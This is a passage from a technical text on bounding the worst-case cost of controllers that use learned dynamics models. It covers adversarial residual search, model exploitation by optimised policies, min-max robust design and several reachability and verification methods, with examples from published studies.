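With a controller that switches between modes, the signs can be wrong too. Suppose the residual puts a drone at a position between −1 and 1. The cost equals the position, except that below −0.8 the controller switches to an emergency landing and the cost is 5. In normal flight the cost rises with position, so the search chooses 1 and returns a cost of 1. The worst case is in the opposite direction, below −0.8, and no derivative taken in normal flight can reveal it.

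The engineer can handle switches by searching in two stages. The first looks for a residual sequence that triggers the switch, using the distance to the threshold as the cost. The second starts from that sequence and uses the real cost. Replacing the switch with a smooth ramp can also help the search, provided the engineer evaluates the result with the original controller.

### Controllers drawn to the model's errors

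The analysis so far has fixed the controller and varied only the residual. But many controllers are optimised on the learned model itself. The optimiser selects whatever behaviour the model predicts will perform well, including behaviour that appears to perform well only because the model is wrong.

Suppose an engineer compares 1,000 controllers that all have a true cost of 10, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 6.8 on average. If the engineer chooses that controller, the model will have underestimated its cost by more than three standard deviations on average, even though the model's predictions are unbiased across all 1,000 controllers.

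*RENEW* (2026) calls this by its common name, model exploitation. A policy achieves high predicted returns by using transitions that the model predicts wrongly, and those returns do not carry over to the real environment. (The return is the total reward, so a high return corresponds to a low cost.) *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a value inversion, in which a policy that looks better in the model is worse in reality. It also relates exploitation to earlier work on planner overfitting, which found that planning over a shorter horizon can help when data are scarce.

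An experiment on balancing a pole on a cart shows that ordinary validation can miss a harmful model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reports that Lambert and colleagues used an optimiser to alter the last layer of a learned dynamics model, aiming to worsen control while preserving the model's fit to validation data. Control became much worse, and the fit did not drop. This is close to a fixed-residual search with a plausible set based on validation fit, and the result shows that such a set can contain a very bad model. But because the optimiser changed the model's parameters directly, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

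*PROWL* (2026) rewarded a policy for finding situations that a learned video-game model predicted badly. With only a weak penalty for departing from normal play, the policy swung the camera about roughly twice as fast as policies under stronger penalties. Optimisation led it to extreme behaviour where the model was wrong, though here the reward explicitly encouraged it to find such errors.

A controller that plans with a learned model does not always exploit the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for such a controller. The differences were small on a two-link pendulum swing-up task, across three trained models with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to a short planning horizon and to replanning at every step. Both explanations fit the growth bound, since a shorter horizon leaves errors less time to grow and replanning starts from the measured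 state. The paper did not test either explanation separately.

Some model errors do not affect the optimal input. *Safety-Constrained Optimal Control and Hamiltonian-Gradient Learning for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Kounatidis and Malikopoulos, 2026) extends the earlier result by Malikopoulos to problems with safety constraints. The optimal input minimises the Hamiltonian, so a wrong model still gives the right input if that input also minimises the model's Hamiltonian. For a convex problem, it is enough that the model's Hamiltonian and the true one have the same slope with respect to the input at the optimum.

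The test case is a robot's cruise control, with unknown dynamics ẋ = ax + bu + d and a cost that includes ru². If J(x) is the remaining cost, the best input is −bJ′(x)/(2r), so the controller needs only the product bJ′(x), which is a straight line in x. The method learns this line's slope and intercept while the robot drives, without identifying a, b and d separately.

However, the conditions are demanding. One of the theorems requires the model and the real system to follow the same optimal trajectory. Since both receive the same inputs, the model can be wrong only away from that trajectory.

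### The min-max problem and the order of moves

A designer who wants protection from the worst residual has to solve

min over π of max over f in F of J(π, f).

The inner maximum is the worst-case search for a given controller, and the outer minimum chooses the controller with the mildest worst case.

The worst-case cost can depend on whether the designer or the adversary moves first. Let the next state be u + f, with u and f both between −1 and 1, and let the cost be its distance from zero. If the designer chooses u first, the best choice is u = 0, and the adversary can then make the cost 1. If the adversary chooses f first and the designer can see it, u = −f makes the cost 0. In general, moving second is never a disadvantage, but a real controller goes into service before anyone knows the true residual, so the designer has to move first. Curi and colleagues accordingly define robust performance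 against an adversary that responds to the finished controller.

The designer should also choose a feedback rule rather than a sequence of inputs. Take x⁺ = x + u + f, starting at zero, where the adversary chooses f between −b and b at each step. For any input sequence chosen in advance, the adversary can push the state at least 50b from zero in 50 steps. With the rule u = −x, the state always stays within b of zero. Min-max design over input sequences therefore greatly overestimates the worst case for a controller that will measure the state at each step.

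Feedback around an unchanged plan may not be enough either. In a simulation from *Robust Differential Dynamic Programming* (2022), the nominal controller swung a pendulum back and forth many times before balancing it upright. This is risky if friction is uncertain, because friction may remove energy faster than the controller adds it. Robust design changed the whole movement as well as the strength of the feedback. The robust controller swung the pendulum up faster, which left time to correct errors at the top.

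A simple way to try to solve the min-max problem is to alternate between the two players. *Deep Variational Koopman Models* (2019) describes such a scheme for a set of sampled models: find the model that predicts the highest cost for the current inputs, improve the inputs for that model, and repeat until nothing changes. But the scheme may never converge. In the one-step example, suppose there are two models, f = 1 and f = −1, and the designer fully optimises u for one model at a time. The input then alternates between −1 and 1, and each choice has a cost of 2 under the other model. The scheme never finds the best input, u = 0, which has a cost of 1 under both models.

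Remembering past adversaries fixes this:

1. Design a controller for the fitted model.
2. Search for the worst residual under that controller, and add it to a list.
3. Redesign the controller to lower the highest cost over all the residuals on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds nothing much worse than the list already contains.

In the example, the list soon contains both models, and the third step gives u = 0. Each round needs a new search because every redesign changes the closed loop and therefore which residual is worst. If the search stops at a local maximum, the final controller may still be vulnerable to residuals that the search missed.

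### Predictive control as a game with one costate

Pontryagin's principle can treat the controller and an adversarial disturbance together. *A Pontryagin-based Game-theoretic Approach for Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Pagone, Zino and Novara, 2023) applies it to a controller that plans over a short horizon, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. The method chooses the input u to minimise a cost and the disturbance w to maximise it. Subtracting a multiple of w² from the cost penalises large disturbances.

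Each player has its own Hamiltonian and costate. The two costates end with opposite values and obey the same linear equation backwards in time, so they remain opposite throughout. The planner therefore has to compute only one of them. If a single input and a single disturbance enter the dynamics as g(x)u + h(x)w, and their squares have weights R and S in the cost, the best choices are

u = −g(x)λ/(2R) and w = h(x)λ/(2S),

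each clipped to its limits. Here λ is the gradient of the remaining cost, which is minus the costate p used so far. The input pushes against this gradient and the disturbance pushes along it. The charge for w² makes the disturbance vary smoothly, whereas the residual adversary jumps between the edges of its band.

The 2023 test used a Van der Pol oscillator with an uncertain coefficient. The total control effort was 1,514 without a disturbance. With a disturbance, it rose to 2,559 for the nominal controller and 1,978 for the robust controller, which also overshot less.

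In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust NMPC via Pontryagin’s Minimum Principle*, Pagone, Calogero and colleagues (2025) added a moving target and obstacles, and simulated a ground vehicle that had to follow a figure of eight for ten seconds. The vehicle could drive at up to 2 m/s and turn at up to 180 degrees per second. Every 50 milliseconds, the simulation drew a new disturbance that added 1 to 2 m/s to the speed and turned the vehicle left at 45 to 90 degrees per second. The nominal controller could not follow the path, while the robust one stayed close to it. Over the whole run, the robust controller's inputs differed from those of an undisturbed vehicle by 5.61, and the nominal controller's by 8.85.

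These disturbances always push in the same direction. The nominal controller assumed no disturbance, so part of the robust controller's advantage may come from accounting for that direction. A fairer comparison would include a nominal controller that estimates the average disturbance and cancels it. The test also used random disturbances, so it did not measure how either controller performs under the worst sequence.

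The equations are also only necessary conditions. The 2023 paper states that even if neither player can improve the Hamiltonian at any instant, the order in which they move may still affect the total cost. It also leaves open whether the closed loop is always stable.

### Reinforcement learning with an adversary inside the band

Curi and colleagues put the adversary directly inside the confidence band of a learned model. The next state in their model is

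μ + βησ,

where η is a function of the state and the actions that takes values between −1 and 1 for each component. Choosing η is the same problem as choosing the residual's position in its band, though they train a neural network to do it instead of using costates. Their system also has an external opponent who can, for example, apply forces or change the friction of a road. Each round of learning has three steps:

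1. Choose the controller that does best against the opponent, assuming that η helps the controller. This encourages it to try promising manoeuvres that the model does not yet know well.
2. Choose the opponent that does the most damage to this controller, assuming that η helps the opponent.
3. Run both on the real system and use the data to improve the model.

At the end, the method returns the controller whose pessimistic estimate was best. Curi and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, this controller comes close to the best possible robust controller. But the number of rounds the proof requires grows exponentially with the horizon. With β = 2, each extra time step at least quadruples that number.

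They tested the method on six simulated robots. After training, they froze each controller and trained a new opponent against it for 200 rounds. On a pendulum-balancing task, theirs was the only method that produced a robust controller. Controllers from two of the other methods balanced the pendulum against their training opponents but failed against the new ones. A controller can therefore perform much worse in its worst case than it did against its training opponent.

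A controller trained against an adversary that tries too few conditions can perform badly under others. This happened in a version without the pessimistic step. When the adversary could choose the pendulum's mass, it quickly settled on a small mass and never changed it. The controller learned to handle that mass and did poorly with others.

### The price in nominal performance

Protecting a controller against the worst case can make it perform worse under the model it was designed for. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, measured this by training controllers with and without an adversary that could alter the state, action, observation and physical parameters. The table gives the average costs for swinging up a pendulum on the simulated nominal systems. The Furuta pendulum is mounted on a rotating arm.

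| | State cost, standard | State cost, robust | Action cost, standard | Action cost, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pendulum | 22.3 | 24.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 14.4 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Furuta pendulum | 22.3 | 37.0 | 5.9 | 4.8 |

Robustness raised the sum of the two costs by 7 per cent on the simple pendulum, 12 per cent on the cart and 48 per cent on the Furuta pendulum.

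On the physical cart and Furuta pendulum, the robust controller had the lower state cost. Its results barely changed when Lutter and colleagues attached weights to the pendulum, while the other controllers got worse. It reacted to small deviations with large actions, which helped overcome friction in the cart's drive. On the Furuta pendulum, these large actions, combined with small delays in the control loop, made the arm chatter. The delays are dynamics missing from the model, and stronger corrections expose their effect.

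An adversary can also be too strong. One version of the method failed to learn the swing-up because the adversary kept the controller from ever balancing the pendulum and receiving the reward for it. The same version succeeded with a smaller set of disturbances. An unnecessarily large β may cause the same problem in robust design, so narrowing the plausible set can also help the controller learn.

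Curi and colleagues found that their robust controllers often did better than non-robust ones even without an opponent, perhaps because the opponent had pushed the system into situations the controller could learn from during training. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a controller trained against adversarial errors in the aerodynamic model followed its path more closely than a conventional controller under both random and adversarial errors. The conventional controller's average error was 4.98 metres with random model errors and 5.96 metres with adversarial ones, in 1,000 simulations of each kind. Since the two controllers also differed in design, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

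### Using the worst trajectory to choose new data

An engineer can leave the controller unchanged and shrink the plausible set by collecting more data. Good places to measure are the steps of the worst trajectory where β|p_j|σ, the earlier estimate of the adversary's gain, is largest.

For a fixed-residual adversary, the engineer can calculate the benefit of a measurement before making it. The earlier first-order estimate of this adversary's available increase through one component was β√(gᵀΣg), where g is the costate-weighted sum of the features. A new measurement at z, with noise of standard deviation λ, reduces gᵀΣg by

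(gᵀΣφ(z))² / (λ² + σ²(z)).

The formula does not contain the measured value, so the engineer can evaluate it for many candidate points and pick the best.

The earlier two-step example, with features (1, x) and plausible weights up to 0.2 in length, shows how strongly the answer depends on the controller. Here β = 2, so each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and λ = 0.1. The table gives the percentage by which one measurement lowers the adversary's available increase if the fitted weights stay the same.

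| Measurement | Controller u = −1.5x | Controller u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| At x = 1 | 3% | 40% |
| At x = −1 | 37% | 1% |

The model is equally uncertain at both points, so measuring wherever σ is largest would not favour either one. Under u = −1.5x, the adversary relies mainly on the slope of the residual, which the measurement at −1 helps to determine. Under u = −0.5x, the measurement at 1 is the useful one.

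*Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) sets up a learning problem of this kind for vehicles whose tyre-terrain interaction is hard to model. It uses a separate Gaussian process for each residual component and updates them during driving. Modelling the components jointly could capture links between their errors, but may slow the updates.

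The engineer cannot make the real residual match the adversary's, so the real drone will not follow the worst trajectory by itself. The test pilot or controller has to steer it to the states of interest. Because those states may be dangerous, it is safer to approach them in stages, refitting the model and repeating the search after each flight.

Choosing the data also requires a limit on how unusual the test conditions can be. In *PROWL*, the weakly constrained policy found large prediction errors, but training on the resulting data caused visual artefacts instead of improving the model. Stronger penalties for departing from normal play prevented this. A worst-case search has a similar safeguard because the costate gives no weight to errors that do not affect the task. However, the search can still lead to states that the drone would reach only under a very unlikely residual.

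After each round of measurements, the worst trajectory usually moves to a different part of the state space, because the adversary can now do less harm along the old one. The engineer can stop when the highest cost found is acceptable. If the remaining harm comes from states that are too dangerous to visit, the engineer needs either a physical limit on the residual there or a controller that keeps the drone away from them.

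## From a bad case found to a proven bound

The search returns one plausible residual and its cost, J_found, so the true worst-case cost U is at least J_found. The search may have stopped at a local maximum, so finding nothing bad does not show that the controller is safe. A guarantee requires an upper bound, J_bound, from a calculation that covers all plausible residuals at once:

J_found ≤ U ≤ J_bound.

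Suppose a flight fails if its cost exceeds 10. If J_found is 12, the controller fails under a residual that the data do not rule out. If J_bound is 8, no plausible residual can make it fail. If J_found is 7 and J_bound is 15, a plausible residual might still make it fail. The engineer can then keep searching for a worse residual, tighten the upper bound, or split the plausible set into pieces and bound each separately. The engineer can discard any piece whose bound is below J_found, because it cannot contain the worst case.

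In the earlier two-step example with the controller u = −1.5x, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound equal to the cost the search found. The first residual lies between −0.283 and 0.283, so x₁ lies between −0.783 and −0.217. The term −0.5x₁ is then at most 0.391 and the second residual at most 0.254, so x₂ cannot exceed 0.645. The bound also holds for a fixed residual, but it is loose there because the worst fixed residual brings x₂ only to 0.497.

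Over longer horizons, interval arithmetic usually gives bounds that are far too wide because it ignores how the components of the state move together. For example, suppose a two-component state rotates by 45 degrees at every step without growing. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square, so after ten steps the computed box is 32 times as wide as necessary. More elaborate methods try to avoid this growth.

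### The convex-hull theorem

Pontryagin's principle can itself give an upper bound for some systems. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, studied systems in continuous time of the form

ẋ = a(x) + G(x)w,

where the disturbance w can take any value in a set 𝒲 at each moment. Their theorem describes the convex hull of the reachable set, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the set.

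Their costate has the opposite sign to the one used so far. Written q, it points in the direction in which the adversary wants to push the state. The state, costate and disturbance follow

ẋ = a(x) + G(x)w

q̇ = −[∂(a(x) + G(x)w)/∂x]ᵀ q

w = the point of 𝒲 that lies furthest in the direction G(x)ᵀq.

The method starts from the known state x₀ and a costate q(0) of length one, and integrates all of this forwards to the final time T. It repeats the calculation for every possible direction of q(0). The theorem states that the convex hull of the resulting end states equals the convex hull of the reachable set. The proof has five steps:

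1. Every extreme point of the hull is a reachable state that lies furthest in some direction d.
2. By Pontryagin's principle, the trajectory to that state satisfies the three equations, and its costate ends at q(T) = d.
3. Finding this trajectory for a given d is hard, because the state is known only at the start and the costate only at the end. A numerical solver could again stop at a local optimum.
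4. Starting from a given q(0) is easy, because the equations then determine everything that follows. Multiplying q(0) by a positive number does not change w, so costates of length one cover all cases.
5. Some of these trajectories do not end at the furthest state in any direction. They do no harm, because they are real trajectories and end inside the reachable set.

The end states therefore include every extreme point of the hull and nothing outside it. The method avoids local optima by computing every candidate that meets Pontryagin's conditions instead of searching for the best one. This is practical when there are few state variables. With two, the possible directions of q(0) form a circle, so one angle replaces the adversary's infinitely many choices over time.

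The theorem requires four conditions:

- The functions a and G are smooth, with slopes that are limited and change at a limited rate.
- The matrix G(x) is square and invertible, so there are as many independent disturbances as states.
- The set 𝒲 is convex, and its boundary is smooth and curved everywhere, like that of a ball or an ellipsoid.
- The starting state is a single point, or can lie anywhere in a set of the same type as 𝒲.

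An invertible G ensures that G(x)ᵀq is never zero, and the curved boundary ensures that exactly one point of 𝒲 lies furthest in each direction. Together, these conditions exclude the earlier cases in which a zero costate component does not determine the adversary's choice.

### Boxes and missing disturbances

A separate confidence band for each component makes 𝒲 a box, and a box has flat sides and corners. Lew and colleagues replace the box |w_j| ≤ 1 with the rounded set

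|w₁|ˢ + … + |w_n|ˢ ≤ 1,

which lies inside it. Enlarging this set by a factor of n^(1/s) gives one that contains the box. The theorem applies to both, so the true hull lies between the two computed ones, and they approach each other as s grows. With three states, the factor is 1.12 for s = 10 and 1.01 for s = 100. The rounded set also turns the adversary's jump from one edge of the band to the other into a steep but continuous change.

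If disturbances enter only some of the states, Lew and colleagues add small artificial disturbances of size ε to the others. Every trajectory of the original system is still possible, so the new hull contains the true one and extends beyond it by at most a constant times ε.

The drone that moves along a line without feedback shows how much this costs. Its acceleration can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s² at every moment, which in continuous time can put its position 20 centimetres off after two seconds. The error enters only the velocity, so G is not invertible. Let an artificial disturbance also change the position at a rate of up to ε, and let the two disturbances, each divided by its limit, form a point in a disc of radius one. For the furthest forward position, the costate is (1, 2 − t), and the drone can reach

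∫₀² √(ε² + 0.01(2 − t)²) dt.

The bound is 20.2 centimetres for ε = 0.01 m/s and 29.6 centimetres for ε = 0.1 m/s, so it is close to the true value when ε is small.

In this linear example, the equations show in advance that the starting direction (1, 2) leads to the furthest position. In a nonlinear system, the link between the starting and final directions depends on the trajectory, so the method has to try every starting direction.

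### Putting a confidence band into this form

To apply the theorem to a learned residual, write component j of the closed loop as

ẋ_j = h_j(x) + μ_j(x) + βσ_j(x)w_j, with −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1.

The functions now describe rates of change instead of one-step changes, and include the controller's rule u = π(x). The disturbance w_j gives the residual's position within its band, from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top. In the theorem's notation, a is h + μ, and G is a diagonal matrix with entries βσ_j(x). As before, the costate equation includes the derivative of βσ_j(x), which sets the band's width.

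The matrix G is invertible only if every σ_j is positive. Smoothness requires this too, because a feature model's σ = √(φᵀΣφ) can have a kink where it reaches zero. For example, the drag model f(v) = wv has a standard deviation proportional to |v|, with a kink at v = 0. Random Fourier features avoid this unless all the cosines are zero at the same state. If σ reaches zero, the engineer can replace it with √(σ² + ε²), which is smooth, always positive and never smaller than σ. This widens the band by at most βε on each side.

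The controller must also be smooth, which excludes one that clips its commands at the motors' limits. A smoothed version meets this requirement, but the bound then applies to the smoothed controller. A drone's residual usually changes its velocity directly but not its position, so the engineer also needs the artificial disturbances. All of these changes except smoothing the controller enlarge the set of possible trajectories, or can be made to.

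In discrete time, computing p_{t+1} from p_t requires inverting the Jacobian A_t. If a controller cancels the state in a single step, A_t is zero and has no inverse. Even when the inverse exists, A_t depends on the residual at step t, which depends on p_{t+1}, the quantity being computed. The continuous equations avoid this circularity, but they allow the adversary to change the residual at any moment, and solving them numerically introduces a small error.

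### From end states to a bound on the cost

If the cost is a convex function of the final state, such as the squared distance from a target, its maximum over the hull equals the worst-case cost. A convex function reaches its maximum over a convex set at an extreme point, and every extreme point of the hull is reachable.

Other costs can cause false alarms. Suppose a drone passes a tree on the left under some plausible residuals and on the right under others. The hull of its possible positions contains the tree, even if no trajectory hits it. Lew and colleagues suggest dividing the starting directions into regions and computing a separate hull for each, but they did not test this.

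For a cost that accumulates over time, the engineer can add the running total as another state, ż = c_π(x), and find its highest final value. No disturbance enters z directly, so the engineer must again add a small artificial one.

A computer can try only a finite number of directions, and the hull of the resulting end states lies inside the true hull. Without a correction it therefore gives a lower bound, just as the search does. To get an upper bound, let ρ be a spacing such that every direction is within ρ of one that was tried. Let C₁ limit how fast the end state changes with the starting direction, and let C₂ limit how fast that rate changes. Lew and colleagues prove that the computed and true hulls differ by at most

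(C₁ + C₂)ρ²/2.

Enlarging the computed hull by this distance gives a set that contains all reachable states. The error shrinks with ρ² because the true hull has a smooth boundary. Near the state furthest in some direction, the boundary runs almost at right angles to that direction, so a boundary point slightly to the side reaches almost as far.

Halving the spacing ρ divides this error by four but multiplies the number of directions needed by about 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a system with n states. That factor is 2 for two states and 2,048 for twelve. A drone with twelve states needs at least 22,000 directions even at a coarse spacing of 0.5.

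### The neural controller and the spacecraft

Lew and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated two-state system with a neural network as its controller. They replaced the network's kinked activation functions with smooth ones. They computed the hull from 1,000 directions, then simulated 100,000 random disturbance sequences over four seconds. All the trajectories stayed inside the hull.

Random sequences rarely reach the extremes, so a second comparison, which used a hull from 10,000 directions as the reference, was more informative. In it, the estimates from the theorem were orders of magnitude more accurate than those from random sampling. Each random sequence has 32 numbers, two for each of 16 time steps, whereas each direction is one angle. The formal verification tool ReachLP gave a valid outer bound, but it was too large to show that the controller stabilises the system.

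The other main test was a predictive controller that turns a simulated spacecraft to a target orientation. Unknown torques of up to 0.01 acted on the spacecraft, and its angular velocity and control torque about each axis had to stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The angular velocities form a three-state system of their own, so 50 directions were enough for a spacing of about 0.5. The controller enlarged the computed sets by the error bound and chose a plan that kept all the enlarged sets within the limits.

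In 100 runs with random starting states and disturbances, the controller always found a plan and never violated a limit. It replanned about 20 times a second on a laptop. These runs rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a violation rate above 3 per cent under such random conditions, but they do not test the worst disturbances.

| Method | Time per estimate | Result for the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
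| Convex hull from 50 directions | 350 µs | Close to the reference |
| Random sampling | 150 µs | Much too small |
| Lipschitz bound | 35 µs | Much too large |

The Lipschitz bound was so wide that a controller using it would have rejected a plan that the convex-hull method accepted.

The enlarged sets in this test are not strictly proven bounds. Lew and colleagues estimated C₁ and C₂ from 100,000 samples, and the largest rate in a sample can be lower than the true maximum. A full proof would need limits on these constants derived from the equations.

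### Lipschitz ellipsoids

The fast method in the spacecraft test is the ellipsoid method that became too conservative in the earlier lane-change test. It moves an ellipsoid along the planned trajectory with the Jacobian of the dynamics, then enlarges it at each step to cover both the disturbance and the error of this linear approximation. With a single state, the radius r grows by the rule

r⁺ = L r + b + C r²/2,

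where L is the closed-loop gain on the planned trajectory, b is the largest disturbance, and C limits how fast the Jacobian changes.

The squared term can make the bound grow without limit even when the real system is stable. With L = 0.9 and C = 1, the radius settles at 0.055 for b = 0.004, but eventually grows without limit for any b above 0.005. If the real system is linear and b = 0.006, its deviation never exceeds 0.06, but the rule gives no finite long-run bound because it includes the worst-case curvature at every step.

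These ellipsoids therefore suit short horizons, narrow bands and strongly stable loops. They need only one pass along the trajectory, so they scale to more states than the convex-hull method. But the engineer must know a valid C, and a single value for all states can be far too high for most of them.

### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

Pontryagin's principle follows the gradient of the remaining cost along one trajectory. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis computes the remaining cost itself, for every state. For a fixed controller in discrete time, the calculation works backwards from the last step with

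V_t(x) = c_π(x) + max V_{t+1}(h_π(x) + f),

where the maximum is over all residual values f in the confidence band at x. The engineer stores V on a grid of states. Since the maximum at each state covers the whole band, the calculation does not stop at a local optimum, though the grid introduces some error.

Wang and colleagues used the continuous-time version to design and analyse a controller. Their V is the smallest distance from failure along the trajectory. The controller is chosen to make this distance large, and the model error to make it small. The error has the form d₁(x) + d₂(x)u, so it can depend on the input u, and d₁ and d₂ can each vary within the ensemble's band. As with the residual adversary, the sign of a derivative determines which end of its interval each error takes. If an input's effect is so uncertain that it could be either good or bad, the best choice for that input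 is zero.

Besides the pendulum, they tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, carrying a load. They modelled it with four states and trained the ensemble on 120 recorded trajectories of about five seconds each. The robot had to stay inside a rectangular area. It left the area from two starting positions that were safe according to the average model, but stayed inside from two nearby positions that were safe under the ensemble's error intervals. This confirms that ignoring model error can cause failures on a real robot, but four runs cannot confirm a claim about every state in the safe set.

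Grids limit the method to a few state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables need 100 million points and twelve need 10²⁴. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not scale well to more state variables.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, replace the grid with neural networks. They divide the horizon into windows and train a network for the last window first. Once it is accurate enough, they freeze it and use it as the starting point for the preceding window. To find the best control and the worst disturbance, they try each control and disturbance variable at its upper and lower limits and compare the values of the next states. This gives the sign of each variable's effect without computing a gradient, and takes two evaluations per variable.

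Feng and colleagues applied the method to problems with up to 80 state variables and to collision avoidance on a physical model car. But the network only approximates V. Training penalises misclassifying an unsafe state as safe more heavily than the opposite mistake, which makes that error less likely but does not rule it out. A simulated failure from a state classified as safe shows that the classification is wrong, but finding no failure does not prove that the state is safe.

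### Dissipation inequalities along a trajectory

A dissipation inequality gives an upper bound without computing the worst disturbance. It uses a storage function, a quantity that limits how much more deviation can build up. Suppose a deviation x follows ẋ = −x + w, starts at zero, and |w| never exceeds b. Choose the storage function

S = x² + b²(T − t).

The rate of change of S is −2x² + 2xw − b². Adding x² gives −(x − w)² − (b² − w²), which is never positive, so S falls at least as fast as the integral of x² grows. S starts at b²T and is never negative, so the integral of x² over the whole trajectory is at most b²T. For T = 10, the bound is 10b², while the true worst case, with w always equal to b, is 8.5b².

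For a larger linear system, the storage function is xᵀP(t)x, and a computer searches for the matrices P(t) that give the lowest bound. An integral quadratic constraint describes the uncertainty by limiting an integral of squares and products of signals. A residual within its confidence band satisfies such a constraint because its squared distance from the mean is at most (βσ)² at every moment.

Seiler, Moore and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to a two-link robot arm following a five-second path in *Finite Horizon Robustness Analysis of LTV Systems Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*. They linearised the arm's equations along the path, included an uncertain joint, and bounded the ratio of the final joint-angle error to the overall size of the disturbing torques. The bound was 0.0592 with feedback and 941.6 without it, so for this arm model it is useful only when the analysis includes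 the controller. In 100 simulations with random uncertainties, the final error always stayed within the bound. The calculation with feedback took 103 seconds.

In *Trajectory-based Robustness Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*, Seiler and Venkataraman (2023) bounded the tracking error over the whole path. They found that uncertainty in the torque at the base of the first link accounted for nearly all of the bound, while uncertainty at the base of the second had little effect. In a case with separate uncertainties at both joints, their algorithm gave a bound of 0.139 in 95 seconds. A common approximation, followed by one check, gave 0.140 in about six seconds.

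In both papers, the upper bound applies to the linearised model of the arm. Seiler and Venkataraman assume that the neglected terms are small and note that other work shows how to bound them. Until someone bounds them, the result is only an estimate for the arm itself. The simulations in the 2017 comparison also used the linearised equations, so they could not reveal errors caused by linearisation.

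### Differentiable reachability

The 45-degree rotation showed that boxes grow too quickly when a method ignores how the state's components move together. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, keep track of most of this dependence. They describe the possible states as

x = c + Az + e,

where z ranges over a box of initial uncertainties and e lies in a small interval that covers everything the linear part misses. In the rotation example, the matrix A rotates with the state and e stays at zero, so the set does not grow at all. To pass such a set through a neural network, Shen and Chou use a verification method called CROWN to find two parallel linear functions that enclose the network's output.

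All the steps are matrix operations that run in parallel on a graphics processor. In one test with a random neural model, the tool was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN to all time steps jointly, but its bounds were slightly looser. Splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed sets from 91.9 to 27.6 but raised the computing time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

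The largest test used six simulated quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. The tool computed a bound over 100 steps in 0.20 seconds. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large as the range of 100,000 random simulations. Part of this difference may be states the quadrotors can actually reach, since random simulations miss the extremes.

A simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The bound on the horizontal position of its tip was 0.84 wide, compared with 0.48 for random simulations. Splitting the initial set into 512 parts reduced the width only to 0.74. Long horizons were harder still. For a quadrotor with a neural controller over the longest horizon tested, 42 per cent of the trajectories had no finite bound, and splitting reduced this to 24 per cent.

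In these two larger tests, only the starting state was uncertain, and the model was exact. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics and suggest adding model-error bounds. For a per-step adversary, the engineer would add an uncertain variable for each residual component at every step. For a fixed residual, the engineer could add the weights to the state as constants. The linear part would reflect that the same weights act at every step, which avoids some of the pessimism of letting the residual vary between steps. But 100 weights for each of two components would add 200 variables, and no published test shows how tight the bounds would be.

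Because the computed sets are differentiable, Shen and Chou can also train models to make the sets smaller. This produced much tighter bounds but slightly less accurate predictions. Such training requires caution when the model represents a real machine, because a model that damps errors is easier to verify but may hide an instability in the machine. The engineer should check that the smaller sets still contain trajectories recorded on the machine.

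| Method | What the bound covers | Main gap in the guarantee | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | All states reachable at each time, for smooth systems | Constants estimated from samples | The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of states |
| Lipschitz ellipsoids | A tube around one planned trajectory | A valid limit on curvature | Explodes with long horizons or wide bands |
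| Hamilton-Jacobi on a grid | The worst case from every state | Grid error | A handful of states |
| Neural Hamilton-Jacobi | The same, approximately | The network's error | Applied to 80 states, but without a proven bound |
| Dissipation inequality | Deviation of a linearised system | Linearisation error | Minutes of computing for an arm with four states |
| Differentiable reachability | All states of the learned model | Model error, unless added | Looseness over long horizons; tested on 72 states |

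For a system with two or three states, the convex hull or a grid is a good first choice. A drone with twelve states has too many for a grid, so differentiable reachability is more promising, especially over a short horizon. The engineer can run the costate search alongside any of these methods. If the cost it finds is close to the upper bound, more computing can change the answer very little.

### What every upper bound takes for granted

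All these bounds guarantee that the cost is at most J_bound if the true residual is in the plausible set. Wang and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee holds if the true model error lies within its interval at every state.

A bound on trajectories from a known start requires the band to hold only at states inside the computed reachable sets. The true state starts inside these sets, and if the band holds at the current state, the next state is inside them too. So the engineer can concentrate the coverage tests on this region.

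If the band holds at all inputs with probability at least 1 − δ, then the bound on the cost also holds with probability at least 1 − δ. An upper bound computed with β = 2 has no such guarantee unless the engineer can justify that value in some other way.

The gap between J_found and J_bound measures only how well the engineer has solved the worst-case problem for the chosen set, not whether the set is right. In the earlier example, compressing two features to one wrongly shrank the band at v = −1 from ±2.83 to zero, so the gap for a single step from that velocity would also be zero.
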